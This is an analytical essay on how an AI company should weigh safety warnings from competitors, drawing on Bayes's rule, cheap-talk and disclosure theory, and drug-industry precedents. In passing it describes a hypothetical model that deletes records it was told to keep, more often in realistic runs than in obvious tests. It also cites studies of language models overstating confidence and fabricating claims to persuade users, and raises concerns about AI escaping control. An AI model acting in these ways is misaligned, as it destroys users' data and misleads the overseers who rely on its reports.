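Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a post that Mowshowitz (2026) answers in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino saw four main points of criticism, including these three:

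- **Blocking a model.** The Commerce Department could ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, supported by an independent evaluator's assessment.
- **State laws.** The federal law would override some state rules on AI safety. States could still legislate on matters such as child protection and whistleblowers, and their common law on liability would remain.
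- **Risk thresholds.** The draft copied its definition of a sufficiently serious risk from existing California law.

Safety advocates thought the draft was too weak. Critics said the Commerce Department would have to prove too much before a court would block a model. Cimino compared the power to existing emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz objected that those are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI could be irreversible. He said the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. He also pointed out that the company would choose the evaluator, who might be the government's only source of information from inside the laboratory. Anthropic seemed to him to be putting its business interests first.

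If Sacks's accusation were correct, one would expect nearly the opposite complaints. A company trying to burden its competitors with regulation would be unlikely to write a bill that made it difficult to block a model. The provision overriding state laws would also reduce compliance costs for every developer, including Anthropic's competitors.

The draft could still have served Anthropic, since one mild federal law might suit it much better than strict laws in several states. Carney's complaint that big business creates its own regulations would also apply to a weak bill as well as a strict one. But a company that wants weak rules would do better to play the danger down than to exaggerate it.

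The bill may also have a more innocent explanation. Cimino said that members of Congress had asked what Anthropic's ideas would look like as a bill, and that some would be reluctant to pass one that didn't limit regulation at some level of government. He added that the ideas in Amodei's essay on pacing were too new to have been drafted as legislation, promised to revise the language on state laws, and agreed that it was probably time to reconsider the risk thresholds. Mowshowitz accepts that a draft bill is an opening request and need not contain everything a company wants, but he thinks Anthropic should have asked for more. Safety advocates, the "Baptists" in Yandle's terms, rejected the bill, which at least suggests that Anthropic had not written it to please them.

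### A reputation for safety

A company can profit from looking careful even if no law passes. A hospital may prefer the supplier that talks most about safety, and a worried researcher may accept a lower salary to work for that supplier. Axios wrote that Anthropic's regulatory efforts might help it recruit "safety-first researchers". A company that issued warnings for this reason would probably focus on dangers that make its own precautions look good, and be most vocal when it was about to sell something.

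OpenAI and Anthropic each filed for a stock market listing in June 2026, according to Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19. The company raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest listing ever, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86*. Amodei's essay came out between Anthropic's filing and its listing.

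In an Associated Press analysis, Garance Burke connected the warnings to these plans and wrote that the companies' gain might lie in political goals and in the money that they and their investors stood to make. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, had resigned and called for a pause in development to keep "superhuman" systems from escaping their makers' control. According to the analysis, the companies saw this as an opportunity to present themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed capital.

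Rolfes described how this could hurt smaller companies. If the largest developers look like the safest choice, investors fund them, and chipmakers and cloud companies supply them with computing power, leaving less of both for everyone else. "They're creating a wall or a moat within this sector," he said. This could happen without any regulation, so exempting small companies from regulation would not prevent it.

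Anthropic's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had been calling for regulation for several years, which is a fair answer to the suggestion that it began warning of the danger only as its listing approached. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told the AP that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. According to Kahn, OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and some of its largest runs were still on hold in August.

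It is also unclear whether alarm helps to sell shares. Amodei's essay described an industry that might lose control of dangerous technology, and AI stocks fell in the following days. Investors may pay more for a company that seems to have such technology under control, so an executive who cared only about the share price would probably have talked about Anthropic's precautions and left out the part about AI agents taking over the internet.

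Anthropic announced its pause on general releases eleven days after its listing. This counts against the theory that its warnings were only a sales pitch for the shares, because in that case it might have become quieter once it had sold them. But the evidence is only moderate, since the announcement came too late to affect the price Anthropic got for the shares.

Recruitment limits how much a company can exaggerate. An engineer who joins Anthropic because of a warning will soon see some of the evidence for it, and may leave or complain if the evidence is poor. Customers and small investors never see it from inside the company, so a company could exaggerate to them more easily.

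### Advertising by alarm

A company that calls its model dangerous is also calling it powerful. If Larkfield announced that its new model could break into a bank's computer network, the bank would worry, but it might also want to pay to use the model to test its defences. Altman made roughly this complaint about Anthropic's marketing of Mythos.

Fear works as advertising only when the danger comes from an ability close to one that customers want. The skills a model needs for hacking are close to those customers want for programming, and the knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon is close to what a drug company would pay for. Malfunctions, such as deleting records the model was told to keep, don't attract customers. A company using fear as advertising would therefore talk mostly about dangerous skills and say little about malfunctions.

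Anthropic's report on a Chinese espionage campaign made Claude sound like an accomplished hacker, and its September 2026 assessment of four cybersecurity incidents may have done the same. But the assessment also described a model that opened an individual's personal information, which would put off most buyers, so advertising is a better explanation for the espionage report than for the assessment.

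The accusers' best example is probably recursive self-improvement, which Amodei has warned about. Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* that, according to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, Anthropic has also pitched this ability to stock market investors as a core advantage. The two statements are compatible, since the ability could be both dangerous and profitable. But a company that makes money from an ability it warns about has a reason to exaggerate how close that ability is.

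The advertising may also do the industry more harm than good. Gavin Baker, an investor who appeared on the same podcast as Sacks in August, blamed Amodei for encouraging the public's hostility to AI, which has contributed to opposition to new data centres. Amodei's defenders could cite this harm as evidence that he is sincere, because a company would not knowingly damage its own market. But Amodei said he didn't think AI leaders' warnings were the main cause of the hostility, which he called "a crisis of trust". If he's right, his warnings harm the company less than Baker supposes, which also makes them weaker evidence of his sincerity.

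Some critics suspect that the companies want to change the subject. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of unproven threats puts Silicon Valley in a more comfortable position than talk of surveillance, the use of AI in war or the environmental effects of data centres. AI Now similarly says that in 2023 existential risk often eclipsed the material harms of corporate AI in policy debates. However, Shoker's list of neglected topics also included uncontrolled hacking incidents, and Amodei's essay drew attention to one of those by giving it as a main reason for slowing down, though the essay may well have drawn attention away from military AI.

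### The opposite accusation

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by CAIS published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says that Anthropic warns about recursively self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", and uses "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

CAIS supported the statement with three charges. Besides pitching self-improving AI to investors, Anthropic had weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 by dropping its commitments to pause on its own, and it had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. (The Responsible Scaling Policy is the company's set of rules for handling increasingly dangerous models.)

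Sacks and CAIS both think that Anthropic profits from talking about safety. But Sacks thinks Anthropic overstates the danger to get strict rules, while CAIS thinks the danger is real and that Anthropic behaves as if it were smaller. If Anthropic did lobby to weaken safety bills, that supports CAIS's account and makes Sacks's harder to believe. The statement also accuses the company of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", which could describe either a strict law or a weak one.

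Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a signatory, develops the criticism under his screen name in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He doesn't claim to know whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because one expects to do it more safely than the competition, but he argues that anyone who does so has an even greater responsibility to change the circumstances that make it seem necessary. He also describes a September interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. Amodei turned to Coxon's resignation and insisted that Coxon had not mainly been worried about Anthropic, a claim Coxon disavowed almost immediately.

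If Soares's account is fair, Amodei was willing to say in the interview that the industry was dangerous, but became defensive when the danger seemed to come from his own company. This is a small example of how a reputation for safety can distort a warning. A rival should watch for what Anthropic leaves out about itself as well as what it exaggerates about everyone.

The coalition had interests too. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open models. Publishing the statement a day before the listing gave it the most attention and could have done Anthropic the most financial harm. But most of the listed signatories are professors, campaigners and writers with no obvious commercial stake, and they include both people who want AI built as fast as possible and people who want to stop it. Such a mixed group probably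 had no single commercial motive. Its members also disagree about how dangerous AI is, so their agreement about Anthropic's conduct is weak evidence on whether Anthropic's warnings are true.

### Which motives fit which warnings?

| Possible gain | Own-model warning | Rival-model warning | Industry-wide warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing a rival | Plausible if the warner tells others to wait and launches on time itself | Strong, especially just before the rival's launch | Plausible for a leader, or for several leaders who would save money together |
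| Regulatory advantage | Weak unless the warner also asks for a law | Weak | Strong in theory, but the leaked bill and the exemptions count against it |
| Reputation for safety | Moderate: candour looks responsible, but the facts may be embarrassing | Strong | Strong |
| Advertising by alarm | Strong for dangerous skills, weak for malfunctions | None, because it would advertise the rival's model | Moderate |

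The desire for a reputation for safety is the hardest motive to rule out, because almost any warning, true or false, can improve a company's reputation. A desire to influence regulation is easier to test for, because a company that wants a law eventually has to put what it wants in writing. Its rivals can then look for exemptions and work out who would pay.

Larkfield doesn't ask for a law in its notice, and the fault it describes would not attract customers. The remaining possible gains from exaggerating are the delay to Osier's launch and the credit Larkfield would get for its candour. If Larkfield also postponed its own launch by six weeks, it would gain very little from the delay.

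## How far should a recipient discount a warning from a rival?

A recipient should discount a rival's warning to the extent that the rival would have issued it even if the danger were not serious. The recipient can calculate this discount with Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Depending on the probabilities involved, a rival's motives can make a warning worthless or hardly weaken it.

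### The false alarm rate

Suppose that, before reading Larkfield's notice, Osier's safety lead sees a 10 percent chance that the training method the two companies share has left a serious flaw in Osier's model. The lead also thinks Larkfield would issue a warning 90 percent of the time if there were a serious flaw and 30 percent of the time if there were not. The 30 percent figure is Larkfield's *false alarm rate*.

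In 1,000 cases like this one, the flaw would be serious in 100, and Larkfield would warn in 90 of those. It would also warn in 270 of the 900 cases where the flaw isn't serious. Of these 360 warnings, 90 would be right, so a warning should raise the lead's belief that the flaw is serious from 10 percent to 25 percent.

If *p* is the belief before the warning, *h* is the chance of a warning when the flaw is serious, and *f* is the false alarm rate, then:

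belief after the warning = (*p* × *h*) / (*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

The *likelihood ratio*, *h* divided by *f*, measures how strong the warning is as evidence. Here it is 3, so a warning is three times as likely if the flaw is serious as if it is not. Multiplying the original odds by this ratio gives the new odds, so odds of 1 to 9 become 3 to 9, a probability of 25 percent.

| False alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the warning |
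|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 | 67% |
| 30% | 3 | 25% |
| 90% | 1 | 10% |

Larkfield's wish to delay Osier's launch is not in the formula, so it can matter only by changing *h* or *f*. There is little room for *h* to rise. Even if Larkfield were certain to warn of a serious flaw, the lead's belief would rise only from 25 to 27 percent. The false alarm rate can change much more. A careful company with no stake might warn needlessly 5 percent of the time, and the temptation to spoil a competitor's launch might raise that to 30 percent. A company that ignored its own test results would warn equally often whether or not there was a serious flaw.

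Even in that last case, the lead's belief stays at 10 percent rather than falling to zero, because a worthless warning doesn't remove the reasons for worry the recipient already had. The warning would be a reason to think Osier's model *safer* only if Larkfield were more likely to warn about imaginary flaws than about real ones. A company might do that to make Osier waste time on the wrong problem, but accusing Larkfield of it is much more serious than accusing it of self-interest.

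The lead may not know what sort of company Larkfield is. Suppose it is equally likely to be careful, with a false alarm rate of 5 percent, or opportunistic, with a rate of 90 percent. The chance that its warning is true is then 17 percent. A warning would have a 67 percent chance of being true from a careful company and a 10 percent chance from an opportunistic one, but the answer is lower than their average of about 38 percent because opportunistic companies issue far more warnings. Receiving one therefore lowers the chance that Larkfield is careful from 50 percent to 13.

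Honest researchers can raise false alarms. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) found that affiliation with an interested party easily swayed people's judgments, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgments matched their public statements, which suggests that they believed their biased assessments. Larkfield's researchers could be sincere and still have a false alarm rate of 30 percent, so deciding that they are honest helps the lead less than one might expect.

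The false alarm rate also depends on what the warning contains. Larkfield could write that advanced models "may behave unpredictably" in any year, whatever its tests had found. It would be much less likely to report that its model deleted records in 41 of 200 realistic runs and in none of 200 obvious tests unless it had seen something of the kind. Two sentences in the same notice can therefore deserve very different discounts.

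Two recipients can agree on how much weight Larkfield's warning deserves and still disagree about the danger, because they began with different estimates of it. If the lead had started at 1 percent instead of 10, the notice with a likelihood ratio of 3 would have raised the estimate only to 3 percent, and even a ratio of 18 would have raised it only to 15. Some of the arguments between AI companies about one another's motives may actually be about how likely the danger seemed before any warning.

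### How much can a biased company convey?

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if sending it has no direct consequences for the speaker and the listener can't check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when the speaker knows more than the listener and wants something different, the speaker will, in effect, reveal only which of several ranges the truth lies in. The further their interests diverge, the fewer ranges there are.

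Wolitzky's (2024) MIT course notes, *Lecture 4*, set out the standard case, which can be applied to Larkfield and Osier. Only Larkfield knows the seriousness of the flaw, θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Osier chooses a level of precaution, *a*, and wants it to match θ, so its loss is (*a* − θ)². Larkfield wants *a* to exceed θ by a fixed amount *b*, the bias, so its loss is (θ + *b* − *a*)².

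Larkfield can't credibly report exact figures in this situation. With a bias of 0.1, it would report 0.5 when the truth was 0.4 if it thought Osier would believe it. Osier would learn to subtract 0.1, Larkfield would then add 0.2, and the figures would soon become meaningless.

Two vague messages, "minor" and "serious", can survive. Suppose Larkfield says "minor" when the flaw is below some dividing line *c* and "serious" when it is above. Osier can only respond to the middle of each range, so it chooses *c*/2 after "minor" and (1 + *c*)/2 after "serious". For the arrangement to hold, Larkfield must have no reason to switch messages when the flaw lies exactly on the line. Its ideal precaution there, *c* + *b*, must therefore be halfway between Osier's two responses:

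*c* + *b* = (2*c* + 1)/4, which gives *c* = 1/2 − 2*b*

With a bias of 0.1, the line falls at 0.3. Osier responds with 0.15 or 0.65. If the flaw is 0.3, Larkfield wants a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both. A third message would not fit, because each range in Wolitzky's version must be 4*b* longer than the one below it. At a bias of 0.25, the line reaches zero, the "minor" range disappears, and Larkfield can convey nothing.

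Even two possible messages, with a dividing line at 0.3, reduce Osier's average squared error by 63 percent, from about 0.083 with no message to about 0.031. A company known to exaggerate tells Osier more when it says "minor", which narrows the flaw to a range of 0.3, than when it says "serious", which narrows it only to a range of 0.7.

Larkfield also suffers from the vagueness. In this model its average loss equals Osier's plus *b*², so both would do better if Larkfield could speak more precisely and be believed. Even a self-interested company therefore has a reason to seek credibility, for example by accepting a disadvantage that an insincere company would avoid.

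Some of the theory is more pessimistic. Wolitzky notes that every cheap talk game has an equilibrium (a situation where neither side gains by changing only its own behaviour) in which the messages mean nothing. If Osier ignores every notice from rivals, Larkfield has no reason to write careful ones, and Osier will then be right to ignore them. Messages are also uninformative if the sender always wants the same response. If Larkfield would like Osier to delay whether or not there is a flaw, as in the bottom row of the table, Larkfield's word alone should not change the lead's decision about whether to delay.

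But even a company that always wants a delay may tell the truth about something else. Wolitzky gives an example, based on work by the economists Chakraborty and Harbaugh, of a seller with two products and a buyer who will buy at most one. The seller wants a sale but doesn't care which product the buyer takes, so the buyer can believe the seller about which is better. This raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, Osier might be able to trust Larkfield about whether deleted records are a worse problem than leaked passwords, even if Larkfield is a poor guide to whether Osier should worry at all. This depends on Larkfield not caring which problem Osier works on. If fixing the deletions would take Osier three months and fixing the leaks a week, Larkfield would prefer that Osier work on the deletions. Wolitzky doubts that such equilibria would survive even small changes in the speaker's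 preferences.

#### Rival AI companies in the model

The model fits a notice about behaviour that nobody outside Larkfield can observe, sent just before a competitor's launch. It fits less well when a danger threatens everyone, because a catastrophe would harm all AI companies, including the one that would profit from a rival's delay. If an AI system caused a disaster, governments might restrict the whole industry, and Larkfield's own staff could be among the victims. Larkfield and Osier would therefore want much the same precautions against grave dangers and disagree mainly about minor dangers.

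The model doesn't support treating the gravest warnings as the most credible, because Larkfield can use the gravest words about a slight danger. Even if the bias shrinks steadily from 0.1 for a trivial flaw to zero for the worst possible one, Larkfield can still send only two distinct messages, and the dividing line between them moves only from 0.3 to 0.375. Shared harm makes Larkfield more likely to speak up about a real catastrophe, so its silence becomes more reassuring. Its false alarms become rarer only if they harm it too.

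The model also assumes that Osier knows the size of Larkfield's bias, that the companies communicate only once, and that people lie whenever it benefits them. People in laboratory experiments tend to be more truthful than that. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) cites several experiments in which senders revealed more than the theory predicts. Recipients sometimes gave biased messages too much weight and sometimes discounted them too heavily. A safety lead has no general reason to think that too much suspicion is a safer mistake than too much trust.

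Discounting also can't restore information that a strategic message never carried. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) gave a language model an incentive to win work from a user and told it how likely it was to succeed at each task. The model reported high confidence on 56 percent of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. By their calculation, this reporting eliminated 68 percent of what the user could have gained by delegating, and even a perfectly shrewd user could not have recovered most of that loss. The study involved a seller and a customer rather than two competitors, but the lead at Osier has the same difficulty. Even if a 25 percent belief in each of four identical notices is exactly right on average, the lead still can't tell which one is true.

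### Evidence and silence

Most warnings contain something that a recipient could in principle check. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which speakers can withhold information but cannot lie. Recipients do much better in those models. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) are the classic sources for the finding that a self-interested speaker may end up disclosing everything.

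In Milgrom's example, a salesman can report or conceal facts about a product but can't misreport them. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is unfavorable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

Larkfield's notice doesn't give the rate at which its model deleted records. Suppose Larkfield wants to alarm Osier, its competitor, and Osier could verify any figure Larkfield gave. Suppose also that the rate could be one run in 5, in 50, in 500 or in 5,000. If Larkfield had found one in 5, it would certainly publish the figure, since nothing could alarm Osier more. Because the notice gives no figure, Osier can rule out one in 5. If Larkfield had found one in 50, it would then want to publish too, so that Osier didn't assume a lower rate, and the same reasoning applies to one in 500. Only at one in 5,000 would Larkfield have nothing to gain by publishing, so the lead should assume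 the missing rate is low.

When a company would prefer to hide a danger, the opposite inference applies, and its silence is a reason for more concern. When xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, the natural suspicion was that a report would have been embarrassing or that xAI had done too little testing to report.

Milgrom's result assumes that the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back, which Milgrom acknowledges is an extreme assumption. Larkfield may never have counted its deletions. It may also have a good reason to keep quiet, since the details of a jailbreak help attackers and the details of a training method help competitors. When silence has a plausible innocent explanation, a company can withhold a small number and look the same as a company that has no number. The lead could narrow the possibilities by asking Larkfield whether it has a figure, and a refusal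 to answer would be more informative than an omission.

The recipient's limited attention causes a different problem. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few facts, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. If Larkfield's two-page notice describes three alarming results, the lead should assume that these are the worst three, so no other test came out worse than the mildest of them.

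The number of tests then matters. Suppose Larkfield ran 40 independent tests, each with a 5 percent chance of producing an alarming result by luck alone. At least three would do so about 32 percent of the time. A company could therefore have a false alarm rate of roughly 30 percent even if everything it wrote was true.

Checking also costs money. In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) study communication in which only some claims are checkable and the recipient can afford to check only a few. They point out that costly verification makes silence ambiguous again. They ran tournaments between language models in settings such as insurance claims and used-car listings, and penalized any sender caught lying about a checkable fact. The senders shifted between fabrication, exaggeration and omission as the scope for checking changed. A recipient should therefore worry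 least about outright lies in the parts of a warning that are easy to check, and look for exaggerated adjectives and missing figures.

### Can opposed interests bring out the truth?

Courts rely on opposed advocates to bring out facts that one side would rather omit. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985; journal version 1986) examines when this works for evidence that the listener can verify. A shrewd, well-informed decision maker may not need competing advocates, because skepticism about missing evidence forces even a single advocate to disclose it. Competition is generally not enough to protect a naive or poorly informed decision maker, but if the advocates' interests are sufficiently opposed, the decision maker needs less knowledge and skepticism.

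Larkfield wants Osier to delay, and Osier's sales director wants it to launch. Whichever decision the facts support, the party that wants it will produce the evidence. The lead does not need to guess what either is hiding, as long as both can get at the same facts.

That last condition often fails between AI companies. The sales director can order tests of Osier's model but not of Larkfield's, so nobody with the opposite interest can produce the records Larkfield left out. Yann LeCun had a strong motive to expose a mistake in Anthropic's report on Chinese hackers and named none, but he could not examine Anthropic's logs, so this is little evidence that the report was accurate.

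The companies' interests must also actually be opposed. Anthropic and OpenAI may be on the same side about whether the whole industry should slow down. Nvidia and the publishers of open models would make better opponents, though they can't see most of the evidence.

Competition between speakers can help a listener even when neither speaker can prove anything. Wolitzky describes an arrangement in which two informed parties report what they know, and the listener responds to any disagreement with an action they both hate. Each then does best to tell the truth as long as the other does. Wolitzky cautions that such an action may not exist. Osier has no obvious way to punish two competitors for contradicting each other, though a regulator might have one.

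### When is it a fallacy to consider the source?

People often sensibly consider the source of a claim, as when they ask a second mechanic about an expensive repair. Logic textbooks do warn against rejecting a claim because of who made it, which they call the genetic fallacy or, when the objection concerns the speaker's interests, a circumstantial ad hominem.

A speaker's credibility matters when a claim depends on the speaker's word. Larkfield's statement that its model deleted records is such a claim, because the lead can't see the runs. Larkfield's honesty, competence and interests all affect the false alarm rate, and therefore whether to believe the statement. But if Larkfield's argument that a certain training method could teach a model to recognise tests is good, it would be equally good coming from Osier's own engineers.

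It is a fallacy to treat a motive as proof that a claim is false. In the numerical example, even the worst possible motive only took belief back to 10 percent. It is also a fallacy to keep discounting a claim once the evidence for it no longer depends on the source. If Osier's engineers run the test and find that their model deletes records, Larkfield's launch date is no longer a reason to doubt the warning.

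LeCun's accusation of regulatory capture confuses a reason to ask for more evidence with a reason to reject the claim. Anthropic had an interest in regulation, and its account of how much of the hacking Claude had done presumably rested on records that few outsiders could see. It was therefore fair to ask for more evidence, but Anthropic's interest didn't show that the hacking hadn't happened.

Checking an argument takes time, so a busy safety lead may reasonably use the source to decide which of ten notices to read first. But the lead shouldn't report an unread notice to the board as refuted.

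### Deciding whether to check

Milgrom observes that models of persuasion can help a buyer decide when to rely on a salesman and when to pay for independent information. The lead at Osier has the same choice, and can often make it without judging Larkfield's credibility.

Suppose Osier would lose $100 million if it launched a model without noticing a serious flaw, and a check would find the flaw 80 percent of the time. If the chance of a flaw is 10 percent, the check saves Osier an average of 0.10 × 0.80 × $100 million, or $8 million. A blind search for anything wrong with the model would cost $20 million, so it isn't worth doing.

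Osier can use Larkfield's notice to decide what to test. Its engineers can run the model on the same tasks in obviously artificial and in realistic settings, give it records it has been told to keep, and count how many it deletes in each. If this costs $2 million, Osier comes out $6 million ahead on average. That calculation uses the original 10 percent chance of a flaw, so it holds even if Osier gives Larkfield's warning no weight. At that cost, the test is worth running as long as the chance of a flaw is above 2.5 percent.

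The figures leave out some costs. If repairing a flaw costs $30 million, finding one saves $70 million instead of $100 million, and the value of the check falls from $8 million to $5.6 million. If the test also wrongly flags one sound model in ten, and each false alarm causes $10 million in needless delay, the value falls by another $0.9 million. Osier is still $2.7 million ahead after paying for the test.

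Larkfield's credibility matters more when the response is expensive. Suppose Osier had no cheap test and could look for the flaw only by delaying the launch six weeks, at a cost of $30 million, again with an 80 percent chance of finding the flaw if it exists. The delay would be worthwhile if the chance of a flaw were above 37.5 percent. If Larkfield's false alarm rate is 30 percent, the notice raises the lead's estimate of that chance only to 25 percent, and Osier should launch. If the rate is 5 percent, the estimate rises to 67 percent, and Osier should wait.

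The warning's credibility also affects what Osier should do after a clean test. If Osier gave no weight to Larkfield's notice and started with a 10 percent chance of a flaw, a clean test lowers that chance to about 2 percent, and a second test is not worth $2 million. If the notice had raised the chance to 25 percent, it would still be about 6 percent after the first test. A second test would then be worth $5 million, provided it was different enough to find flaws that the first had missed.

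A rival could try to exploit a recipient that checks every specific warning. Testing for fifty invented flaws, at $2 million each, would cost Osier as much as one real flaw. But Larkfield's warning
 had a 10 percent chance of being right because Osier uses the training method that Larkfield blamed. An invented flaw might have a one in a thousand chance of turning out to be real, so a test for it would be worth only $80,000. Osier should pay for a test only when it has its own reason to think the flaw is possible.

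A recipient can seldom check an industry-wide warning with a $2 million test. For example, no company can find out in a week whether AI systems that help to build their successors will escape human control. A recipient of that warning has to rely much more on its estimate of how often the warner raises false alarms. The proposed remedy, slowing the whole industry, also costs far more than a few days of an engineer's time.

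## How often have competitors' warnings been right in other industries?

Competitors' warnings have mostly been rejected in the drug industry but have almost always been right in software. Between 2011 and 2015, makers of brand-name drugs filed nearly all the requests for the US drug regulator to act against a cheaper copy, and the regulator rejected 92 percent of the requests. In the five years to July 2019, software companies met Google's deadline for fixing 96 percent of the security flaws that a Google team reported to them. The drug makers and Google both stood to gain from a competitor's trouble, so the motive to exaggerate can't explain the difference by itself.

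Both figures are imperfect measures of how often the warnings were right, because a regulator can reject a request even when the danger is real, and a company can fix a flaw that would never have hurt anyone.

### Brand-name drug makers against generics

A generic drug contains the same active ingredient as a brand-name drug and costs much less. The brand-name drug loses between 45 and 90 percent of its market share within a year of the generic's arrival. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve the generic before it can be sold, and anyone who doubts its safety can send the agency a citizen petition. The brand-name company is well placed to do this because it has studied the drug for years, but it also gains from every day of delay. Healthcare Brew's *Citizen petitions can curb generic drug competition, costing billions* (2023) cites a study that found petitions delayed generic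 versions of the insomnia drug Ambien by 1,225 days. Sanofi, which makes Ambien, had $3.1 billion in sales during that time, or about $2.5 million a day.

Carrier and Minniti (2016), in *Citizen Petitions*, examined all 124 petitions from 2011 to 2015 that asked the FDA to act against a pending generic. Brand-name companies made up 92 percent of the filers. The FDA made 109 decisions, granting 9 requests and denying 100.

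The timing of the petitions makes the companies' motives look suspect. The FDA denied 49 of the 50 petitions that arrived within six months of the end of a patent or other legal protection. Bayer filed a petition the day before a patent on its contraceptive device Mirena expired. Teva filed eight over seven years to protect its multiple sclerosis drug Copaxone, two of them more than 130 pages long, and the FDA denied all eight. *Empirical Evidence of Drug Pricing Games* (2017) also concluded from the timing that companies used petitions as a last-ditch effort to hold off competition.

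The 92 percent denial rate depends partly on how one counts mixed decisions. The FDA granted 23 requests in part, and Carrier and Minniti classed 17 of these as denials and 6 as grants, depending on whether the company had won anything that mattered. For example, Abbott wanted stricter treatment of competing testosterone gels, and the FDA refused but agreed to keep considering the labels. Calling that a denial seems fair. But if every partial success counts, 26 of the 109 decisions, or 24 percent, gave the petitioner something. In the FDA's reports, which cover a longer period, 66 percent of decisions were outright denials.

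A denial also doesn't prove that the concern was baseless, because the FDA rules on the requested action as well as the danger. In 2011 two companies warned about impurities in the painkiller oxycodone that might damage DNA. The FDA agreed to require limits on the impurities or studies showing they were harmless, but refused the extra stability tests the companies requested. It had been working on the impurities since 2002. If it had denied the petition because that work was enough, the danger would have been just as real.

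The 92 percent figure is not the drug makers' false alarm rate, because that rate also depends on how many sound generics reached the market without anyone petitioning against them.

The most likely explanation for so many failed petitions is that a petition can be profitable even if it fails, because it can delay a generic. The FDA has up to 150 days to answer and may hesitate to approve the generic in the meantime. The law lets the agency dismiss a petition at once if its main purpose is delay and it raises no valid issue on its face, but as of 2016 the FDA had never used this power. How much delay petitions cause is uncertain. Using a narrow definition, the FDA found that only six petitions had delayed approvals since fiscal year 2008, by 9 to 138 days. Carrier and Minniti suspect there were more, because the agency approved six generics, each on the same day it rejected a petition against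 it.

AI companies' warnings about each other's models have no such automatic effect. Osier can launch its model even if no one has answered Larkfield's complaint. If a law required a regulator to investigate every complaint before a release could go ahead, Larkfield would be in much the same position as Teva.

### Drug trials paid for by a competitor

Drug companies also run trials that compare their own drug with a competitor's. In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) took 30 abstracts of such trials of newer antipsychotics and replaced the drug names with "Drug A" and "Drug B". Two physicians who didn't know who had funded the trials then judged which drug each abstract favoured. They judged that 27 of the 30 favoured the sponsor's drug.

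When different companies tested the same two drugs, they tended to reach opposite conclusions. Eli Lilly's trials generally favoured its olanzapine over Janssen's risperidone, while Janssen's generally favoured risperidone. Unless the companies were asking different questions, at least some of their conclusions must have been wrong.

The researchers found subtle ways a company could tilt a trial, such as the choice of dose, but did not accuse anyone of inventing data. Evidence from the mid-1990s suggested that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 milligrams a day, and that more would increase side effects such as movement problems without helping the patient. Competitors nevertheless ran trials that allowed 10 or 12 milligrams. Other trials capped olanzapine at 15 milligrams, below its most effective dose. Short trials also give olanzapine an advantage, because doctors can start it at full strength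 but have to raise the dose of risperidone gradually.

When companies wrote up the results, they often described the sponsor's successes in detail and gave the failures a sentence at the end, or left them out. Some companies presented one trial at several conferences under different lead authors, so that it looked like several independent trials. Peer review did not remove the pattern, since 19 of the 21 abstracts that had passed it favoured the sponsor.

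Heres and colleagues admit that they could not prove these choices changed the results, because doing so would have required rerunning the trials. They also found that company-funded trials often had better methods than independent ones, some of which had as few as nine patients in a group.

A sponsor's claim could also be true. *A meta-analysis of head-to-head comparisons of second-generation antipsychotics* later pooled 78 blinded studies with 13,558 participants and found that olanzapine reduced symptoms more than risperidone did, as Lilly had maintained. It also found olanzapine superior to quetiapine, which contradicts the last of the three results in the earlier paper's title. But olanzapine is likely to cause weight gain, so a competitor that measured weight gain could truthfully report that its own drug did better.

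A company comparing AI models can make similar choices. If Larkfield reported that Osier's model deleted more records than its own, the result might depend on the instructions and permissions Larkfield had given each model. Heres and colleagues suggest asking the maker of the competing drug to recommend the dose. Larkfield could likewise let Osier choose the settings for Osier's model. If the model still deleted records, the result would be more convincing.

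### Edison and alternating current

In the 1880s Thomas Edison's company supplied American homes with low-voltage direct current, which flows one way. In 1886 George Westinghouse began selling alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. It was sent at high voltage, so it could travel further over thinner, cheaper wires, and a transformer lowered the voltage before it reached the customer. By the end of 1887 Westinghouse had 68 power stations to Edison's 121, and Edison's salesmen were losing contracts to cheaper competitors.

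In the spring of 1888, overhead wires killed several people in New York. The engineer Harold Brown then began campaigning to limit alternating current to 300 volts. The limit would have made alternating current nearly useless for carrying power over a distance, but it would not have affected Edison's New York network, which never exceeded 220 volts.

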